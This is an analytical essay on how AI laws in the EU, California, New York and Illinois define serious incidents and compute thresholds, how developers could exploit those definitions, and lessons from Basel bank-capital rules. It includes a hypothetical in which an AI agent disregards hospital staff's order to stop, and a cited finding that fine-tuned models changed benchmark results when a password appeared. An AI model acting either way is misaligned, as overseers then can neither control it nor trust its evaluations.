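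The Act uses this definition in two separate reporting duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. One applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists. The other applies to providers of models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it can help model developers interpret the definition but doesn't settle how it applies to them.

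### One hospital incident under four laws

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to look after its computer network. The agent runs on a frontier model whose developer sells it in the EU and in all three states. One night the agent shuts down servers that it wrongly identifies as infected. Doctors can't open patient records for three days, a patient dies after a delayed operation, and the losses reach $40 million.

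Under the EU Act this is a serious incident, because a person died and the malfunction led to the death at least indirectly. The developer must report it to the AI Office. Developers that signed the Code have between two and 15 days to file the first report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that tracks AI safety policy. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

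The Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hospitals can count as critical infrastructure, but the servers came back after three days, so the developer has a decent argument that the disruption was reversible and that the ten-day deadline applies. The argument would be weaker if the hospital permanently lost the records.

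The incident might count in the EU even if the patient had survived. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it, serious harm to health includes conditions that prolong a hospital stay. A $40 million loss could also be serious harm to property, for which the Act sets no minimum amount.

In the three states, the death and the losses are far below the thresholds for a catastrophic risk, since $40 million is 4% of $1 billion. Nobody accessed the model's weights either. The developer therefore has to report the incident only if it was a "loss of control", which requires just one death or injury but which none of the three statutes defines. If the agent followed its instructions and made a bad guess, the developer can reasonably call it a malfunction and report nothing. If the agent carried on after the hospital's staff ordered it to stop, the case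 for reporting is strong. The case is less clear if the agent exceeded its permissions, and competent lawyers could disagree about it.

| Law | Words that decide | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | "death of a person", "directly or indirectly" | AI Office | Ten days for the death, two if the disruption was irreversible |
| California SB 53 | "loss of control" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
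| New York RAISE Act | "loss of control" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or from a reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | "loss of control" | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |

All three states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This incident might pose such a risk while the records are offline.

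The deadlines differ in both starting point and length. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the developer finds logs that strongly suggest the agent ignored an order to stop, and that its lawyers decide on 20 March that this was a loss of control. In Illinois, the report would have been due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and has until 4 April. New York's text includes both starting points, joined by "or", and is most naturally read as using the earlier one. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this ambiguity by keeping only reasonable belief as the starting point.

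A developer that operates in all three states probably gains little from the difference in deadlines, since it has to meet the shortest one anyway. It gains more from how it classifies an incident. If it decides there was no loss of control, it can report nothing in any of the three states without lying, even though it has to report in the EU on the basis of the same logs.

All three states require every frontier developer to report, but their penalty sections apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

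New York and Illinois also copied, with changes, California's option for developers to follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's own. New York requires developers that use this option to send it copies of their federal reports. Illinois can accept a federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits, so a federal rule without that requirement might qualify in California but not in Illinois.

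### Small harms that add up, and near misses

Definitions can also miss incidents that nearly everyone would want to catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten documented cases. They started with 27 candidates from AI law, public health, finance, aviation and other fields, and kept eight.

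An assessor works through the eight criteria in order, first checking that AI was a cause and that the incident is in scope. If the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control, the assessor escalates it at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, treats them as a group. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be undone, and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

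Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage and the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok. Two cases led to alerts. The three discarded cases were military targeting systems, a suspected ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

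The researchers wrote the criteria, scored the cases themselves, and then used what they learned to criticise the EU Act and SB 53. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. They did not count how many of the ten incidents either law would have missed. The results are useful for finding gaps in the legal texts but can't show how much those gaps matter in practice.

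The most interesting gap for regulatory arbitrage concerns harms that are small one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. The researchers thought a single image might score two or three on their severity scale, where four is "severe". Another case involved roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases escalated only because the criteria allowed the assessor to add incidents together. (The paper is a little confusing here, as it also reports that neither case reached level four in any single category of harm.)

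SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to attack hospitals unsupervised, and over three months it attacks 30 of them, seriously injuring two patients at each. The 60 injuries exceed the threshold of 50 if the campaign counts as one incident, but not if each attack counts separately. The developer could also argue that there was no loss of control, because the agent was obeying its user. The developer first decides how to count, and the statute gives officials little basis for correcting that decision. Counting matters less for reporting in the EU, where serious harm to one person is enough. European financial firms already follow a stricter rule that requires them to combine IT incidents with the same root cause.

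Near misses are another gap. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires developers to report them, although aviation authorities routinely investigate near misses. In one of the two alert cases, security researchers broke into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. Little harm followed, but someone with worse intentions could have done a great deal of harm with the tokens.

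Waiting for harm before counting an incident is a particular problem when model weights are stolen, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards on other computers. The researchers criticise SB 53 for counting such a theft only if death, injury or property damage follows, but they took that list from the whistleblower definition. The definition that governs reporting doesn't include property damage, so their criticism is stronger than they realised. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

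Agencies could be overwhelmed if developers had to report every near miss and every troubling conversation. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers instead report abnormal changes in the rate of harm, much as banks already monitor fraud losses. But developers haven't yet agreed on a numerator and denominator for that rate. OpenAI has published figures on users with "risk factors for psychosis, mania, and suicidal ideation", and Anthropic on conversations with "disempowerment potential". These measures overlap but aren't equivalent, and a developer that sets its own baseline can make the same trend look normal or alarming.

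### Definitions in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Its dataset contains 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills adopted or published by 30 July 2026, each coded provision by provision.

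The researchers found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a related term such as generative AI, in 17 of the jurisdictions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Of the 101 documents, 58% were meant to govern this kind of AI but did not define it. The researchers write that jurisdictions are most precise "where precision carries the least consequence". Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the binding texts were vaguer than the rest, with 15 of 20 lacking a definition.

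The definitions also differ from those in the American laws. In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions, a model is covered if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as compute, and a power to designate models. A developer can't easily avoid a description like "generative AI" by training slightly less, so the planning described earlier for compute thresholds is of little use there, though the developer can still argue about what the words mean. Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four clearly describe a system built on one. The rest leave unclear whether a duty belongs to the model's developer or to the company that sells the finished product.

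In many places, no AI rule would require anyone to report the hypothetical hospital incident. The survey found no serious-incident reporting provision for general-purpose AI in eight of the 20 jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Most existing reporting duties use channels built for other purposes and fall on companies that regulators already supervised, rather than on the model's developer.

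The researchers chose the sample for these numbers instead of drawing it at random. They also built their framework partly from the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU comes out as the most complete. A count of provisions doesn't measure how strong each one is. Schwab and colleagues' coding rules left out duties triggered by near misses, so they can't tell a country without such a duty from one whose duty they excluded. They still say they found the same gap on near misses as Gomez and colleagues. The two papers also aren't independent, since both come from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact and Schwab worked on both.

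### Thresholds that developers write themselves

Neither the EU nor the American states specify how capable a model must be before its developer has to add stronger safeguards against biological weapons. The states require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but leave them to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in those frameworks. In Illinois, this requirement does not start until 2028.

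Developers had already chosen different thresholds by the time California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework based its threshold on people with low to medium resources and the additional severe harm expected in a set of reference scenarios. xAI's Risk Management Framework used a rate instead, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Developers revise these documents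 often, so the wording may have changed.

A model could easily cross one of these thresholds and not another. Suppose that 5% of novices can make a certain toxin with the tools of 2021, 15% can with today's public AI models, and 18% can with a new model. The new model adds 13 percentage points over the 2021 tools, which looks like meaningful help, but only three over today's public models. If the toxin could kill only a few people, the model might also stay below a threshold that depends on severe harm. And if its safeguards block 98% of restricted queries, it passes a test based on how often it answers such queries, whatever it could do without the safeguards. Because that rate depends on which queries are counted, a developer can lower it by adding crude requests that any model would refuse.

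The statutes settle little of this. "Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help but doesn't specify whether the recipient is a novice or a trained biologist. The exclusion for public information covers only information available from sources other than foundation models, which suggests that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. But the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't set the baseline for a developer's tests.

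Differences between frameworks therefore create different legal duties. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident. Two developers could release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, and only the one that had promised more would have broken the law. This gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to ask for vaguer promises. A developer can also change its threshold without anyone's permission, though it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify it.

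This freedom has limits. A framework has to address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a developer couldn't leave out biological weapons. The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the statute doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was sensible.

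Developers that sign the EU Code also set their own risk tiers. Before placing a model on the market, they have to give the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, so an official can at least compare different companies' thresholds.

California's legislature wrote in its findings that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law it passed standardises the topics that a framework must cover, but leaves each developer to decide what counts as dangerous. There is a case for leaving the thresholds to developers, because tests for dangerous capabilities are still changing quickly, and a legislature that had fixed a threshold in 2025 might well have chosen a bad one.

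## Theory: when choosing the lenient definition pays

A developer that could escape a legal duty by counting differently, or by selling elsewhere, won't always bother. The change takes work, it may cost the developer customers, and it may end in a fine. For a developer that cares only about profit, arbitrage pays when

S > A + L + p × F

Here S is the compliance cost the developer saves, A is the cost of adjusting its product or records, L is the profit from sales it gives up, p is the probability of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty.

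### Leaving the market or recounting

A hypothetical developer has €300 million in annual revenue, a third of it from the EU, where it makes €20 million in profit. Its new model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly above the EU threshold, and the duties for models with systemic risk would cost it €3 million a year.

The developer could leave the EU, giving up the €20 million and spending another €1 million to end contracts and block European users. It could instead recount its compute. About 2 × 10^24 FLOP went into batches of private synthetic data that it never used for training. The European Commission counts compute spent on rejected samples but not on failed experiments, and the developer's records would support either description of these batches. If it calls them failed experiments, its total falls to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it keeps all its customers.

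Recounting carries some risk of a fine. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer could be fined up to €15 million. The table assumes a 5% chance of the maximum fine.

| € million a year | Leaving the EU | Recounting |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of adjusting | 1 | 0.2 |
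| Profit lost | 20 | 0 |
| Expected penalty | 0 | 0.75 |
| Net gain | −18 | 2.05 |

Recounting stays profitable until the chance of the maximum fine reaches about 19%. The rule is vague, which keeps that chance low, because officials would have to show that the developer's description was wrong, and a court might forgive an honest mistake.

Actual compliance costs are uncertain. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and could add up to 17% to development costs. They compare these costs with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, but that is the maximum for prohibited uses of AI, so a model developer risks a smaller fine than their comparison suggests.

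Stricter duties increase S, which raises the reward for avoiding them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that under risk-based laws, as duties grow with assessed risk, firms gain more from reducing their formal exposure than from reducing harm. A legislature that makes duties stricter therefore also has to make avoidance more expensive.

The condition also explains when a firm wouldn't need arbitrage. California caps fines at $1 million per violation and exempts smaller developers from them, so some developers might save money by ignoring the law rather than paying lawyers to plan around it. In practice, a company that breaks the law risks more than the fine, because it also has to consider its reputation, investors and business customers.

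### How governments and companies respond to each other

The benefit of choosing the lenient definition changes once governments react. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a three-step game. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, evade the rule or leave the market. If they evade it, the government either tolerates this or tightens the regime, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad.

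Evasion here means only that a company moves an activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to serve customers in the stricter one. This is difficult for a carmaker, whose cars customs officers can stop at the border, and much easier for a company that delivers its product over the internet. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully relied on the "fair use" defence against copyright claims. European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning, because it covers only acts in Europe, yet Europeans could use the finished service.

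Lancieri and his co-authors still consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they keep it.

The EU AI Act took this last step from the beginning, so a developer gains little by moving its training cluster abroad, except perhaps on copyright, where it is unclear whether EU law covers training done elsewhere. But extending a law's territory does not prevent recounting. The hypothetical developer stays in the EU, accepts that the Act applies to it, and disputes only the number. The three-step game leaves out this kind of arbitrage, which probably matters more than relocation for compute thresholds.

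When the jurisdictions are countries, a lenient rule may be deliberate. Companies can reward a country for light regulation by bringing jobs and exports, as technology companies did in Ireland. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives. A government that wanted AI investment could similarly try to attract it with a high threshold or a vague counting rule.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonisation, one powerful jurisdiction setting the rules for everyone, or fragmentation so severe that companies build separate products. They expect mostly fragmentation, with cooperation where it brings clear economic gains, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial strength. The framework sorts the possibilities well but has no numbers, so the forecast depends on their reading of politics.

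### Three places to avoid the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues looked in the EU Act for "avoision", the behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that Pollman also discusses. They included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the law, defeated its purpose and made economic sense. They sorted the strategies by the part of the Act a firm would target.

A firm can try to stay outside the Act's scope altogether. It could run an AI system in another country and send the results to an employee there, who makes a decision about a customer in the EU. The firm would argue that the customer received a human decision and no AI output. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers likewise avoided the rules by using radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that weren't legally "genetically modified".

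Other strategies rely on exemptions. The Act exempts models that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A firm could label product work as research and later use the results in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits.

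A firm that can't escape the Act may still get into a category with lighter obligations. The Commission can use benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, to classify a model as a systemic risk. A developer therefore has a reason to report the benchmarks on which its model looks ordinary, which it can do without changing the model. Yew and colleagues call this "benchmark shopping". A developer could also spread training across many devices, some of them out of its reach, and then say with some justification that it couldn't measure the total compute.

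Most of this is hypothesis. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of such a new law, so they draw on precedents from whaling and agriculture. Courts may also rule out some of the strategies. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. To limit harmful loopholes, they recommend independent assessments and technical standards, including ones for choosing benchmarks and for counting FLOP in decentralised training.

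### The Brussels effect

Sometimes a company instead follows the strictest large market's rules everywhere. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Her theory also covers other governments copying the EU's laws.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, sets out two of Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect. Producers must find it hard to divert their business away from the strict market, and they must find it hard or expensive to supply that market separately. The second condition depends on whether keeping separate versions costs more than following the strict rules everywhere. If separate versions cost a developer €10 million a year, and following the EU's rules in the rest of the world costs an extra €4 million, it will use one version. If separate versions cost only €1 million,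 it will keep two and follow the EU's rules only in the EU.

Early forecasts of the Brussels Effect for AI were optimistic. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought it particularly likely for large US technology companies whose systems the Act classifies as "high-risk". Crum is more doubtful, because data protection law dealt with fairly well-understood harms, whereas AI carries much deeper uncertainty and the Act consists largely of procedures that leave much undecided.

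The sharpest disagreement is over whether companies can split AI compliance by market. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that companies will use the European package of evaluations and reports widely if one package costs less than a separate one for each jurisdiction. Six weeks later, in an article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argued that the paperwork is cheap to split. The EU's data protection regulation made firms rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data, which left them no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

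Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, argued in October 2025 that the cost of customising models already makes the EU's Code of Practice a worldwide baseline for the developers that sign it. The Code's safety measures apply to the model and not to the products built on it, so a signatory would have to customise its model for each market to offer less safety elsewhere.

Iradukunda seems right about some measures. A developer can't protect its model's weights from theft in Europe alone, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it for every user. But many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a developer can switch those on or off by country. Reports, notifications and deadlines are even easier to vary by country.

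A developer trains its model once, but it can count the compute under one definition for the Commission and another for California with almost no extra work. Even with a strong Brussels effect on safeguards, the developer of the model near 10^26 discussed earlier could still leave synthetic data out of its California count. It would gain less by doing so, because it would already be doing much of the work that California requires.

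### Crowding below a threshold

A threshold that imposes all its duties at once gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose each extra 10^24 FLOP of training adds €1 million to a model's profits, and crossing the EU threshold costs €3 million. A developer planning to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would earn €2 million from the compute above the threshold but pay €3 million for crossing it, so it does better to stop at 10^25. A developer planning to use 1.4 × 10^25 would earn €4 million from the extra compute, so it would cross. If all developers had these profits and costs, models would cluster at or just below 10^25, and none would fall between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25.

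Such a cluster wouldn't prove arbitrage. Some developers in it might have trained smaller and less capable models, which is ordinary compliance, while others only changed how they counted. An outsider would need the training records to tell them apart.

Export controls on computers in the 1990s are a precedent. According to *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the controls used a measure of performance, and people got around them by networking ordinary machines that were each below the limit. The limit applied to each machine separately, so buyers could still get the computing power they wanted from the whole network.

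Regulators can reduce crowding below a threshold by increasing duties gradually as compute rises. They can also add a second measure, but its effect depends on how the law combines the two. Suppose a developer can get below a compute threshold for €1 million and below a capability threshold for another €4 million. If the law covers models that exceed either threshold, avoiding it costs €5 million, more than the €3 million the developer would save. If the law covers only models that exceed both, the developer can avoid it for €1 million. South Korea uses the second design, while the EU is closer to the first because the Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP.

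### When failing models can pass together

Adding tests can also create a new weakness. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a model's answers but can't look inside the model. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that lets it charge more or less depending on its test results. The regulator wants every provider that meets the requirement to expect a profit, and every other provider to expect none and stay out.

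They prove that the regulator can construct such a scheme if and only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing and the set of failing results is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

A hypothetical checklist shows why mixtures matter. To pass, a service must give harmful answers to at most 10% of biology test questions and at most 10% of cyberattack test questions.

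| Harmful answers | Biology | Cyberattacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 16% | Fails |
| Model B | 16% | 2% | Fails |
| Each request sent to A or B at random | 9% | 9% | Passes |

The provider has improved neither model, and somebody who keeps asking will soon reach the weaker one. The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the licence, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn under the same licence. Suppose the fee is €10 million and the licence is worth €8 million for A and €9 million for B. It is then worth €8.5 million for an even mixture, so the provider doesn't buy it. An honest provider whose single model scores 9% on both tests doesn't buy it either, because its results look the same as the mixture's. If the regulator makes the licence generous enough for the honest provider, a provider with at least one of the failing models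 can profit from it too.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a regulator that had banned three patterns of test results. A provider mixed the three equally and got a licence when the regulator compared the mixture with each banned pattern separately. The provider did not participate when the regulator tested against every possible mixture of the three.

A long checklist is therefore harder to game one test at a time, but may be easier to game as a whole. Regulators could ban all mixtures, which would keep some good providers away, or set a limit on a weighted average. With equal weights and a limit of 8%, A, B and their mixture would all fail because each averages 9%, but the honest model would fail too.

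The proof assumes that providers know how their models will perform and enter only if they expect to profit, and that one provider's result doesn't depend on another's. It also assumes that the test results come from the same service the provider runs in practice. This is a large assumption, since Yew and colleagues describe research in which the benchmark performance of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and Claude changed when a prompt contained a password. None of the laws compared earlier uses a licence of this kind. The theorem concerns measures that a regulator can observe from outside, like failure rates, so it doesn't apply directly to training compute.

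### The case for different definitions

Regulators don't yet know which definition is best, which complicates the case for a single common one. Crum draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin about jurisdictions that face the same problem without knowing what works. Each tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere and copies selectively. They may end up with the same rule or keep different ones where their circumstances differ.

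If all jurisdictions shared one definition, any mistake in it would also apply everywhere. Suppose they all excluded the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer could use half of a 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP training effort to generate private synthetic data and report only 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so every regulator would receive a figure below 10^26. As long as the EU counts that compute, at least one regulator learns the full total and can warn the others.

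This variety raises companies' costs. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that uncoordinated AI rules fragment the market and hurt small firms most, until only large ones can afford to operate everywhere. Christoph suggests that regulators could reduce these costs by agreeing on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the model version, the testers' access and the statistical methods, while still allowing different ways of testing. The equivalent for compute would be a list of the operations used at each stage of training, from which each regulator could calculate its own total.

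Regulators also have to try different definitions to learn from one another. New York and Illinois copied California's compute definition, so comparing the three states will reveal little about whether another definition would work better.

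## Controlled comparisons: one portfolio or one model, several results

Regulators can find out how much results vary under one definition by asking several organisations to measure the same portfolio or model. Bank supervisors ran large exercises of this kind after the 2008 financial crisis, and government AI institutes have run smaller ones since 2024. The banks also offer evidence on whether people who measure their own risk lean towards the answer that saves them money.

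### Risk-weighted assets and the capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in plus the profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so regulators require banks to have a minimum amount of it relative to their assets. Because some assets are riskier than others, each gets a risk weight. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its weight.

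Capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has lent companies €100 million and has €5 million in capital. If its average risk weight is 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €50 million and its capital ratio is 10%. The ratio would be 8% with an average weight of 62.5%, and 12% with 41.7%. A bank that can lower its risk weights therefore looks safer without raising capital or making safer loans.

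The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards, originally set the risk weights itself. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, explain that every corporate loan in good standing had a weight of 100%, however risky the company. The Committee's 2004 framework, Basel II, let banks use their own models instead, if their supervisors approved. A bank using the full version of this approach estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year, what share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and how much the borrower would owe at that point. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight. Every bank uses the same definition of the probability of default but chooses its own data and model.

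### Identical assets, different risk

Banks with different customers should report different risks, so comparing their average risk weights proves little. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) therefore compared 32 large international banks' estimates for loans to the same governments, banks and companies. The exercise covered more than 1,000 borrowers, according to Credit Benchmark, a company that sells credit data. For the same assets, the differences between banks could move a capital ratio of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although only the outliers were that far apart.

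The Committee also ran two rounds on the trading book, the securities and contracts that a bank holds to trade. The main measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. In the first round, banks calculated the risk of 26 mostly simple hypothetical portfolios over 20 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the second, in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions worked on a larger, more complex set. An international team of supervisors visited six of the banks to ask how their models worked.

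For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average requirement were €10 million, a bank one standard deviation below it would need about €7 million to €7.6 million, and a bank one standard deviation above it would need about €12.4 million to €13 million.

The banks disagreed more about individual positions than about mixed portfolios, where some of the differences cancelled out. They also disagreed about how much diversification reduces risk. A diversified portfolio is less risky than the sum of its parts because the parts rarely all lose money at once. For the largest portfolio, this reduction ranged from 60% to 87% across the banks' value-at-risk models. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, one bank would calculate a total of €40 million and another €13 million.

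Most of the variation came from choices that the rules left to the banks, such as how many years of past prices to use and how to combine market-wide risks with those of a single security. The Basel Committee then recalculated value-at-risk using the same length of data period, the same method of scaling up from one day to ten, and the same way of calculating the percentile for every bank. The variation fell by only about a third. The rest came from the banks' different calculations of what the portfolios would have gained or lost in the past. This suggests that standardising a metric's most visible settings may not be enough to make it comparable.

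The Committee cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show only the potential variation in risk-weighted assets, not the actual variation. For example, a bank that never trades a certain kind of contract might have a crude model for it, which would widen the spread in the exercise without affecting the bank's real capital. The Committee also didn't try to judge which models were right or how much variation would be acceptable. It considered some variety desirable, since the financial system could be less stable if all banks used the same model.

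The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared 35 banks' estimated probabilities of default on loans to households and small businesses with actual default rates. The estimates were reasonably close on average across banks, but individual banks were often much further off. Local conditions explained part of this. The report also examined data from 37 banks on how much borrowers would owe at default, and found practices that were harder to justify. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks had used data on one class of assets to support estimates for an unrelated one.

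### Honest disagreement and self-serving estimates

Two careful analysts can rate the same borrower differently, so a wide spread doesn't prove arbitrage. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared how nine large American banks rated loans they shared. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the others. That looks more like honest disagreement than a deliberate strategy. But if all nine banks had understated their estimates by the same amount, comparing them with one another couldn't have revealed it.

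Plosser and Santos tested whether banks' risk estimates varied with their incentives, using supervisory data on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from 15 banks. A bank short of capital gains more from a low risk estimate than a well-capitalized one, and the banks with less capital did report lower probabilities of default for the same loans at the same time. The gap was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%. The slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give the largest reduction as 20%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

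Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained after controlling for each bank's lasting characteristics, including any lasting tendency toward optimism. The link was stronger for large and risky loans, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged. If these banks had believed their low estimates, they would presumably have charged those borrowers lower rates.

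The best evidence comes from Germany. When Basel II took effect there in 2007, supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under the new rules and some under the old. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared loans to the same company in the same year from different banks. Each bank had estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimate affected required capital only where the supervisor had already approved the bank's model for that portfolio.

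Where the estimate did affect capital, it was 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5% at the median. Interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Because Behn and colleagues also had data on actual defaults, they could detect a bias that all the banks shared. They calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, the required capital for loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

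Banks don't seem to have deliberately lowered their estimates for existing customers, which didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. By 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The models seem to have become less accurate once capital depended on them. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

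Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, found a similar pattern across 115 banks in 21 countries. After a bank received approval to use its own models, its risk-weighted assets fell relative to its total assets, and neither modelling choices nor better measurement could fully explain the drop. This is weaker evidence than the German study because a bank can change its business at the same time as its models, although the researchers controlled for the types of assets each bank held.

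All three studies that looked for strategic behaviour found it, using different data and methods, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All of them depended on records that AI regulators don't have. German researchers could check the banks because the central bank had data on individual loans and because bad loans eventually default. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk can't be checked this way, because the catastrophe will hopefully never happen.

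### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how much banks can reduce their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the total calculated with the Committee's standard weights.

Suppose a bank has €6 million in capital. Its own models give risk-weighted assets of €50 million, while the standard weights give €100 million. Without the floor, its capital ratio is 12%. With the full floor, it has to use €72.5 million, and the ratio falls to 8.3%.

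Jurisdictions are phasing the floor in at different speeds. The Committee's timetable set it at 65% in 2026 and the full 72.5% in 2028. The EU started in 2025, set the floor at 55% for 2026 and will reach 72.5% only in 2030, with some temporary relief after that. Britain chose to start in January 2027. In 2026, the example bank would therefore have a ratio of 10.9% under the EU's floor and 12% in Britain.

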